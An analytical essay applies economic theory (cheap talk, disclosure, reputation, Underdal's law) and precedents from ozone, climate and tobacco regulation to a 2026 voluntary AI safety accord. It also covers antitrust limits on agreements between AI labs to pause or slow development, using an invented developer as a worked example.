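The boundary comes from a general rule, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives as a condition on neighbouring cut-off points. It implies that each category has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest category has width *w* and there are *N* categories, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total has to equal 1, the length of the scale. Since *w* must be more than zero, *N* categories are possible only if

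2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. Two categories leave 0.6 of the scale to divide equally, which gives *w* = 0.3. With *b* = 0.01, up to seven categories are possible. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the left-hand side is at least 1 even for two categories, so only one is possible. The developer then says the same thing whatever it knows, so the regulator learns nothing from the statement.

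This is one reason interested parties speak vaguely. They may be honest, but nobody would believe them if they were more precise. In this example, vagueness also hurts them, because both sides do better when the messages are more informative. With *b* = 0.1, the two categories remove 63% of the regulator's expected squared error. A developer would often benefit from a way to make precise claims believable, such as an evaluator the regulator trusts.

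The categories are also wider at the safe end. With *b* = 0.1, "risky" covers less than a third of the scale and "safe" covers more than two thirds. Listeners therefore learn more from an admission of danger than from an assurance of safety, at least when the company wants more freedom than they would give it.

A company might also want the same decision whatever the facts, such as permission to release every model it builds. Wolitzky lists this as a case in which cheap talk about a single quantity conveys nothing. Comparisons can still be informative. In an example he takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller gains equally from selling either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. If it says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI company might likewise be believed when it says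 that its safeguards against hacking are weaker than those against biological misuse, even if nobody believes its claim that both are strong enough. But Wolitzky doubts that the result would hold if the seller cared even slightly which good the buyer chose, and an AI company might well prefer that regulators look at one risk instead of another.

### When silence is bad news

In cheap talk theory, the sender can say anything. Grossman and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, instead assumed that people can withhold information but cannot lie, according to the summary in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Under this assumption, silence is very revealing.

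In Grossman's example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100. The seller knows the number in each box, and buyers can count them afterwards. If a box holds ten apples, the seller may say "at least six" but not "at least twelve". Buyers who hear "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's words, the seller does best to state the true number.

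In what economists call unravelling, the seller with the best product discloses its quality first, so that buyers don't mistake it for average. The sellers who stay silent are then worse on average, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Milgrom likewise concluded that buyers would expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

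If Pellworth, the invented AI developer in the water-utility example, had a strict deployment threshold, it could publish it and win some trust. The argument therefore implies that if Pellworth publishes nothing, outsiders should assume it has no threshold, or one so high that publishing it would be embarrassing.

That conclusion depends on several conditions. Outsiders have to know that Pellworth has considered the question, just as the buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Publishing also has to have little downside, whereas a detailed test for dangerous capabilities could give attackers ideas. Finally, others have to be able to check the statement later. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Outsiders can check a promise to withhold a model if eight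 of forty volunteers succeed, provided that they can see the test results, but a promise of "rigorous" controls is closer to the doctor's claim.

Grossman also considered qualities that are too hard to describe or verify, such as how well a car is built. The seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a breakdown. He showed that buyers should be suspicious of anything less than a full warranty, because a full one would benefit both sides if the product were good. An AI company that cannot prove it is careful could likewise promise to withdraw a model after a specified kind of break-in. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. Break-ins also depend on attackers and luck, so a careful company could have good reasons to refuse an unlimited promise.

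### Why the inference weakens in a joint text

A single signatory's objection can keep a clause out of a joint statement. Outsiders can see that the clause is missing, but they usually can't tell who objected.

Silence about thresholds reveals much less about a company when it writes the statement with others. Suppose again that each company has a 40% chance of being careful, independently of the others, and that careful companies would all accept a threshold while careless ones would all object. If a company writes alone and leaves out thresholds, it is certainly careless. If two companies write a text together and leave the threshold out, the chance that a particular one of them is careful falls from 40% to 29%. With six companies, as in the accord, it falls only to 39.8%. All six would be careful only about once in 244 times, so at least one would almost always object, and the threshold's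 absence is almost no evidence about any one company.

Outsiders learn more from an omission if they already thought highly of the companies. If they put the chance that each company is careful at 90%, the same missing clause lowers it to 79%. Both calculations favour the sceptic, because careful companies may also object to the clause, for example if they disagree about the right level, and so may a host government.

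Outsiders can also compare separate statements. Wolitzky describes a simplified case in which two senders know the same facts and the listener can respond to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike. Each sender then tells the truth if it expects the other to. He says the assumption behind this case is not necessarily realistic, and AI companies mostly know about their own models, not each other's. But they study some of the same questions, such as how much a model with a given score on a biology test would help an amateur. If they answered separately, an official could ask why their answers differed, whereas a joint text gives only one answer.

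However, more speakers don't always provide more information. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied several senders who each have to pay to disclose verifiable information. Under some conditions, each sender reveals less when the others reveal more, and adding a sender can leave the listener worse off. Developers that find disclosure expensive might similarly leave it to a rival to explain the risks.

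A company that signs a joint statement without a deployment threshold can clarify its own position by publishing one itself. Most of the companies whose safety policies METR examined had done so, which makes it more informative when a company has not. If a company's own policy also lacks a threshold, it can no longer plausibly blame the other signatories for the omission.

### Whether listeners are suspicious enough

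Unravelling depends on listeners who draw the harsh conclusion. If they treat silence as neutral, companies with bad news can simply keep quiet.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments using a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver who has to act without it. In a hypothetical version, the sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it or hide it but cannot lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. Senders earn more from higher guesses, and receivers earn more from accurate ones. If receivers are fully suspicious, senders reveal every number above 1, so a hidden number must be a 1. If receivers treat hiding as uninformative and guess 3, the average of all five numbers, senders with a 1 or a 2 should hide it. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so receivers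 guess twice as high as they should.

In the experiments, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

Readers of joint statements have few chances to learn from feedback. They would need to find out later what each company was willing to accept, but negotiators rarely publish their drafts, and only a few such statements come out each year. However, the experiment's participants were guessing in a laboratory, whereas officials, journalists and campaigners have professional reasons to look for what is missing. CeSIA and several other critics quickly pointed out gaps in the accord and the Paris Call. The experiment is probably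 a better guide to how a voter or a busy legislator would react to news that six companies had signed a safety accord than to how these professionals would.

### When a public promise binds

Defenders of voluntary statements can reply that a company always risks losing customers, employees or its good name if it breaks a public promise. Klein and Leffler (1981) make the classic argument for reputation in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. According to Rasmusen's (1989) summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers who expect to charge more than their costs in future will keep up their quality to protect those profits.

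Whether reputation keeps Pellworth to its promise depends on how likely customers are to find out if it breaks it. Suppose Pellworth could earn an extra $300 million by releasing its model before the filter is ready, and that customers who trust it bring in an extra $50 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $500 million today if it continues forever. If customers were certain to find out and leave, Pellworth would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise. But if there were only a 50% chance of that, the expected loss would be $250 million, which is less than the gain, so breaking the promise would pay. Reputation deters Pellworth only if the chance is above 60%.

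Reputation best enforces a promise when outsiders can recognise a breach and care enough to punish it, and when the company expects to be in business for a long time. It is less effective when one release could decide who leads the market, because the immediate gain may then exceed any later loss. Reputation helps enforce the accord's dated promises because customers can find out that a company has no auditor on 1 January, but they can't discover that it has broken a threshold it never stated.

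Employees can sometimes enforce a promise that customers can't check. They may have joined the company because of it, they can quote it in internal arguments, and some of them know the test results. This works only if they can object without losing their jobs and care more about the promise than about the value of their shares. Even then, a specific promise helps them more, because an engineer has a stronger argument when citing a promise to "stop at eight" than a promise to be responsible.

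The risk of later embarrassment also makes statements somewhat more credible. Economists model it as a small penalty for lying, and Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel in which even a tiny penalty can change the outcome. Cheap talk always has one possible outcome in which the sender's words mean nothing and the listener ignores them. If words have a literal meaning and lying carries a small penalty, that outcome can disappear in favour of the most informative one, provided that better news always leads to a more favourable message and response. In the regulator's example with *b* = 0.1, this would favour the two-category outcome over the meaningless one, but it would not produce a third category.

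The record so far suggests that companies face only mild embarrassment for backing away from a commitment. Some signatories of the 2023 White House commitments did not say whether they would keep them under a new president. Anthropic faced a little more embarrassment when it gave up its unconditional promise, because it had to explain the change in public and critics could compare the old wording with the new.

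## Why agreements leave disputed points out

Companies that disagree about how dangerous a model may be can still agree to test their models, hire auditors and report incidents. If they insisted on settling a deployment threshold first, they might sign nothing for years, and there would be no agreed audits in the meantime. Some good theory supports partial agreements, and so does a legal problem that critics tend to underrate.

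### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

In a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think animals have rights, and others because the species might be useful to medicine. They can support the same law as long as nobody makes them agree on the reason. Sunstein thought leaving the reasons out saved time, let people show respect for one another's deepest beliefs, and left them room to change their minds later.

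The accord's signatories may well agree on audits for different reasons. One company may want an auditor because it fears losing control of its models, while another mainly wants to reassure customers, and both can hire one without first agreeing on why.

The theory gives less support to leaving out thresholds. Sunstein was mainly defending people who settle a particular case and stay silent about the abstract principle. The accord's signatories instead agreed on an abstraction, "robust" controls, and stayed silent about the particular case of a finished model that may be too dangerous to release. Sunstein also discussed agreements of this second kind, such as constitutional guarantees of free speech that people accept while disagreeing about what they protect. But a constitution has courts that can later decide what it requires, which the accord lacks.

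People can even agree on numbers without agreeing on the reasons for them. In the 1980s, members of the US Sentencing Commission disagreed about whether punishment should give offenders what they deserve or prevent crime. They based their numerical guidelines initially on the sentences judges had imposed in about 10,000 past cases. AI companies could similarly start from the thresholds in their own safety policies, without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

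### Why a number might come too early

Thresholds are hard to measure, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests showed. Even a clear test can give the wrong answer by chance. Pellworth, for example, has to withhold its model if at least eight of its forty volunteers succeed. Suppose the model would really enable 25% of all amateurs to take over a water utility, which is above the 20% that the threshold implies. There would still be about an 18% chance that fewer than eight volunteers succeeded and Pellworth could release the model. If the true figure were only 15%, there would be about a 24% chance that Pellworth had to withhold it. A company that tested three slightly different versions of the more dangerous model, each with new volunteers, would have about a 45% chance that at least one passed.

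A badly chosen threshold may also be hard to change. Once several companies have built their tests and release schedules around a threshold of eight volunteers, any company whose model scores six will resist lowering it to five. Companies may also come to treat the threshold as permission, and release a model that scores seven without thinking much about what the seven volunteers did.

Common reporting could give negotiators a stronger basis for choosing a threshold than they have in 2026. If the signatories of the Paris Call publish comparable test results, and companies report incidents in a common format, researchers could see after a few years which test scores came before real harm.

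These are good reasons to wait, but an agreement could still include a provisional threshold that expires after a year, or a deadline for choosing a threshold. The accord and the Paris Call include neither.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law poses little risk to a company that withholds a model under its own policy, but companies that promise one another to withhold models could violate it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could see a joint pause in AI development as an agreement of that kind.

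The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies its rivals, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, a court has no agreement to condemn. If each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test still delays another's product. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

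Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

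A common deployment threshold would restrict companies less than a pause, because each company would hold back only its own dangerous models and could keep developing others. But it would still be an agreement between rivals about what not to sell. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* puts deployment conditions and release timing among the subjects "closer to the competitive line", whereas companies can more safely share technical information about threats and vulnerabilities. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of such cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause problems.

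Amodei wanted the government to reduce the legal risk. In September he wrote that it should mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or legislation. By October the industry's request was apparently much broader. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

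Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that he and the executives who publicly agreed with him formed an illegal pact that would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself. A few approving posts on social media seem like weak evidence of a conspiracy. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive and could make executives more careful about what they discuss.

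Officials have been sceptical that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

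The accord's promise of regular meetings has no legal force, so it probably changes little. Even if the clause persuaded federal agencies not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could. The clause gives the companies an open and officially approved reason to meet, which may help them defend talks about test methods or incident reports. It would help much less if they used the meetings to decide when to release models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing statutory protections, such as the one for cooperative research, only partially cover pacing agreements.

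Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The signatories could have asked for such a law in the accord. American courts have held since the 1960s that antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. Antitrust law can explain why the companies did not agree on a threshold among themselves, but not why they suggested writing only controls and audits into law.

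### The least willing signatory

A less flattering explanation is the "law of the least ambitious programme", described in 1980 by Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist who studied fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. If an agreement needs the consent of every important party, and each judges it only on its merits, the parties can adopt only what the least enthusiastic one accepts.

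Suppose Pellworth negotiates with four invented rivals. The table scores, from 0 to 10, how strict each company would be without an agreement and the strictest rule it would accept if the other signatories followed it too. A 0 for thresholds means no thresholds.

| Company | Audits, acting alone | Audits, most it would sign | Thresholds, acting alone | Thresholds, most it would sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
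| Pellworth | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Quillon | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Redfern | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Starling | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Tarrant | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If all five have to agree, they can set audits at 6 but have to leave out a deployment threshold, because Tarrant won't accept one. The agreement still makes Quillon's audits stricter by 1 point, Redfern's by 2, Starling's by 4 and Tarrant's by 5, a total of 12. Pellworth already does more than the text requires.

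Tarrant leaves if the others insist on a threshold, and Starling leaves as well if they insist on one above 2. The next table shows the strictest text that each group could sign and how much that text would change the members' behaviour in total.

| Signatories | Audits set at | Threshold set at | Total gain on audits | Total gain on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | None | 12 | 0 |
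| Four, without Tarrant | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Three, without Starling and Tarrant | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Dropping thresholds is the best choice here if a point on thresholds reduces risk as much as a point on audits. It could easily reduce risk more, because an audit may only confirm that a company follows its own lax rules. If it reduces risk more than 3.5 times as much, the agreement between three companies is the best choice. Much of the dispute over partial agreements depends on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

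The five companies could also sign a common text on audits while the three stricter ones signed a second text with a threshold of 5. They would gain 12 points on audits and 2 on thresholds, a higher combined total than in any row of the table. But Redfern might refuse to be bound while Starling and Tarrant released whatever they liked. The second text would also carry more antitrust risk than the first.

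Underdal's law is less restrictive when parties have reasons to sign other than the merits of the text. For example, if a government bought AI services only from companies that accepted a threshold, Tarrant might sign to keep its contracts.

### Why full compliance can be a bad sign

Even if all five companies keep their promise on audits, that may not show that their agreement succeeded. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point about treaties in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that states may comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states usually comply even when violations go unpunished, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little.

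An agreement's depth is the distance between what it requires and what the parties would otherwise have done. If the five companies had set the required number of audits at one, all of them would have complied from the first day without changing anything, so the agreement would have had zero depth.

A deep agreement also needs stronger enforcement, because the parties gain more by breaking it. Bad publicity might deter Pellworth from skipping an audit to save $2 million, but it is less likely to stop a release worth $300 million. So companies that write an agreement without penalties have a reason to leave thresholds out even if they want them. If signatories ignored a threshold as soon as it became expensive, people could trust the next one less.

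The accord's 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor is therefore a poor test of Anthropic and OpenAI. Seventeen days before the accord, both had offered outside evaluators closer access than an auditor needs, so meeting the deadline requires less than they had promised. The other four signatories' actions will be more informative, provided that outsiders can find out what those four had planned before they signed.

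An agreement's depth, meaning how much it changes what its signatories do, is hard to observe. For example, a company might have hired an auditor in August because it expected the government to demand one in September. The accord would then appear to have changed nothing.

### What the executives said in September

Several AI company leaders had publicly supported slowing AI development before their companies signed a text that does not mention it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

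In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wanted to give companies time to make their models safe and evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training. Anthropic committed on its own only to outside evaluation, while the limits on progress depended on agreement with other companies. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that letting outsiders check what a company does is not the same as slowing down.

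In July, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, he agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

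Mark Zuckerberg was not among the executives who publicly backed Amodei that day, and the subscribers' lawsuit does not name Meta. He was more enthusiastic about the accord, calling it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Leaders at four of the six signatory companies had therefore supported some kind of slowdown, yet the accord neither limits the pace of development nor provides a way to agree on a limit. Underdal's law would predict this omission. Nvidia, another signatory, sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it has an interest in rapid development. Trump, the host, was even less willing to accept a limit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".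 Because he also signed the accord, it could hardly have called for a slowdown.

The companies may have had other reasons for leaving pace out. The lawsuit was eleven days old when they signed, and their lawyers may have objected to any mention of it. Or some executives may have supported a slowdown in public because they expected nothing to come of it; Musk's three-word statement did not commit xAI to anything.

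Anthropic's case is the most awkward because it had already described what a credible agreement would need. In June, its in-house institute wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the institute added that such a pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", none of which the accord specifies.

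Amodei has at least kept asking for stronger measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and wider measures to pace development. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in some tension with the institute's offer in June, though he said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. His proposal makes it more plausible that Anthropic wanted a stronger accord than it got, but it doesn't show that the company argued for one in the negotiations.

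### Whether omitted points come back

Defenders of partial agreements often cite the negotiations over the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and monitor threats to the ozone layer and exchange information about them. It set no numerical limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict particular uses, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The negotiators could not agree, so they adopted a separate resolution calling for further talks on a protocol, if possible by 1987.

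Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The US government pushed for deep cuts, members of Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that did nothing, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then cut it to half its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join. The negotiators set these limits before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses. They also arranged regular reviews, and governments agreed in 1990 to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

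Governments tried a similar approach to climate change with much less success. In the 1992 climate convention, they agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not say what level would be dangerous. Developed countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

In 1995 governments returned to numerical targets, giving themselves two years to negotiate them, and in 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions cuts for developed countries. But the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Governments did not formally adopt a temperature limit of 2°C until 2010. By the early 2020s, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels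 were more than 60% above their 1990 level.

After both conventions, countries had a forum, a date for further negotiations and growing scientific evidence. Those conditions were enough to bring numerical limits back, but in the climate case they did not make the largest economy accept them. The ozone talks also had a powerful party pushing for cuts, with a market large enough to influence reluctant countries. It helped that CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business and that substitutes were expected, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and costs may explain the difference better than diplomacy.

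Like CFCs, frontier AI has only a few leading producers, but frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, while CFCs were never DuPont's. The accord's regular meetings give the companies a forum, though antitrust law limits what they can settle there. Evidence is likely to grow as auditors and evaluators start work, if companies let outsiders see it. There is no date for discussing a deployment threshold. The closest is the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards, which the companies could meet without mentioning a threshold.

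The largest difference is which countries are pushing for an agreement. The United States led the campaign for CFC cuts, whereas its president now opposes slowing AI development. Finland and Norway asked in September for international cooperation around defined capability thresholds, but the six companies would lose little by leaving either market.

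## How voluntary promises affect later regulation

Legislators can set a deployment threshold even if companies leave it out of their joint statements. Critics fear that these statements make legislators less likely to do so, and they tend to treat three complaints as one: that voluntary promises delay laws, that they shape the content of those laws, and that the laws then burden smaller rivals.

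These effects don't have to occur together. A promise that delays a law for ten years also spares small companies the cost of complying with it. A law that copies what the leading companies already do may arrive sooner, because legislators have less to draft. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She wants Congress to regulate them. Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, has nearly the opposite worry, and is suspicious of the companies partly because they are asking for regulation. A new law would address Khan's complaint but could confirm Ferguson's suspicion.

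### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the standard economic account of how voluntary action delays regulation. People who want stricter rules have to organise first, which takes time and money, so they campaign only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Companies act before they do, voluntarily improving their conduct until a law would add too little to justify a campaign.

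Suppose that safeguards range from level 0 to level 10, and that level *s* is worth 20*s* − *s*² million dollars to the public, so each extra level adds less than the one before. A campaign would cost the public $32 million and lead to a law at level 8, which is worth $96 million. If the companies do nothing, the public gains a net $64 million by campaigning. But if they voluntarily adopt level 4, which is already worth $64 million, the public would gain nothing by campaigning.

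The companies commit to a standard half as strict as the law would have been. The public is no worse off, because it saves the cost of campaigning for the law. Maxwell and his co-authors identify conditions under which this holds more generally, so pre-empting a law does not always harm the people who wanted it.

The companies have to offer less when campaigning is harder. If a campaign cost $60 million, level 2 would be enough to prevent it, and at $96 million they would not have to offer anything. This implies that companies will do more where their opponents are better organised. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with releases of toxic chemicals across US states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases more where the threat was greater.

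Lyon also mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that firms may cut pollution voluntarily to save money, since pollution can be a sign of inefficient production. That alone would not explain why the cuts followed membership in conservation groups, though a state with many conservationists may also have greener customers.

The good result for the public depends on people knowing what the voluntary measures are worth. If the companies adopt level 1, worth $19 million, and campaigners mistake it for level 4, nobody campaigns and the public is $45 million worse off than with a campaign. American factories have to report their toxic releases, so campaigners could at least see the totals. The mistake is much easier to make with an audit under the accord, because the audit's value depends on controls that outsiders cannot inspect.

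Voluntary action can also hurt the company that takes it. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, modelled regulators who can choose how strictly to enforce a law. In their model, if a company's efforts fail to prevent legislation, the regulator may demand more from it because those efforts showed that it is one of the greener firms. An AI company that publishes a strict deployment threshold similarly shows officials that it can operate under one. Even a company that would withhold a dangerous model therefore has some reason not to publish its threshold.

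### Whether modest promises satisfy people

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. This is a little surprising for activists and officials, who ought to be harder to satisfy than voters.

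The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. That should worry critics of the accord, because Zuckerberg promoted it by saying that the leaders of every major American lab had signed up. A text that leaves out thresholds so that the least willing company will sign may reassure people more than a stricter text with fewer signatures.

Environmental programmes may be an imperfect comparison for AI safety because people have had decades to form opinions about pollution. An experiment also measures how people react soon after they learn of a programme, whereas opinion on AI may depend more on the next incident. Pollsters could test the accord's effect cheaply. Quinnipiac, for example, could repeat its question about candidates who back stricter guardrails and tell half the sample about the accord first.

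### The Frank Statement

Critics of self-regulation most often cite the case of tobacco. In late 1953 American newspapers and magazines reported that cigarette tar had produced tumours on the skin of mice. On 4 January 1954 most of the large cigarette makers, together with groups of tobacco growers and warehouse owners, published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers.

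The cigarette companies accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility", promised to pay for research into tobacco and health, and said they would cooperate with public health officials. They said a respected scientist would lead a new research committee and disinterested scientists would advise it. They also said they believed their products were not injurious. They did not say what finding would lead them to change cigarettes or stop selling them, so the research could continue indefinitely without obliging them to do anything.

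Congress did not require a health warning on cigarette packets until 1965, eleven years after tobacco companies ran an advertisement promising research into smoking and health. The same law stopped states from requiring their own warnings. The promise of research gave legislators a respectable reason to wait, but it was not the only cause of the delay. Nearly half of American adults smoked, tobacco-growing states had powerful senators, and scientists needed time to establish the link between smoking and disease. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades, and that their research committee had been part of the deception.

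AI executives have been far more open about danger than the tobacco companies were. Several signatories of the accord say publicly that their products could cause a catastrophe, which no cigarette maker said in 1954. But the AI companies' promises of controls and audits resemble the tobacco companies' promise of research, because a company can keep either without ever withholding a product.

### What has happened to AI law since September

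After only two months, it is hard to tell whether the accord has delayed a law. Trump opposed restrictions on AI before he signed it, so a strict federal law was unlikely anyway. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None has become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord's framework binding, which would hasten regulation rather than delay it.

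ARI, an American advocacy group, claims in its plan for federal legislation that administration officials are regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, companies have a selfish reason to want a law with a published threshold, because they would at least know which models they may release.

Other governments have continued to legislate. On 10 November, the day after the Paris Call, Australia announced that it would introduce mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. The same day, it released the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the law, including the lack of a definition of acceptable risk and of a power to stop dangerous AI. The committee had finished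 the report by 10 November, so it doesn't show how members of parliament reacted to the Paris Call, but a year of voluntary statements had clearly not satisfied them.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Besides delaying laws it dislikes, an industry can try to get laws it likes. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few companies can each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they spend heavily to get it, while millions of customers each lose so little that they hardly notice. Stigler thought control over the entry of new competitors was one of the favours industries sought most.

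*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts this theory with a later one by Andrei Shleifer, who holds that the growth of regulation in the twentieth century was an efficient way to control business. Both theories can explain a rule that benefits large companies, because a rule that is good for the public can also be good for them. Strict aircraft inspections, for example, benefit everyone who flies as well as an established manufacturer that already has the inspectors.

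Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture too easily. Under their approach, someone who asserts it has to provide:

- an account of what the public interest requires, which others can examine and dispute
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

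They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefits but the rules are still worth having. Carpenter adds "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. Khan's complaint about the accord is closer to corrosive capture, and Ferguson's is closer to the barriers to entry that Stigler described.

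### Testing the accord and its promise of codification

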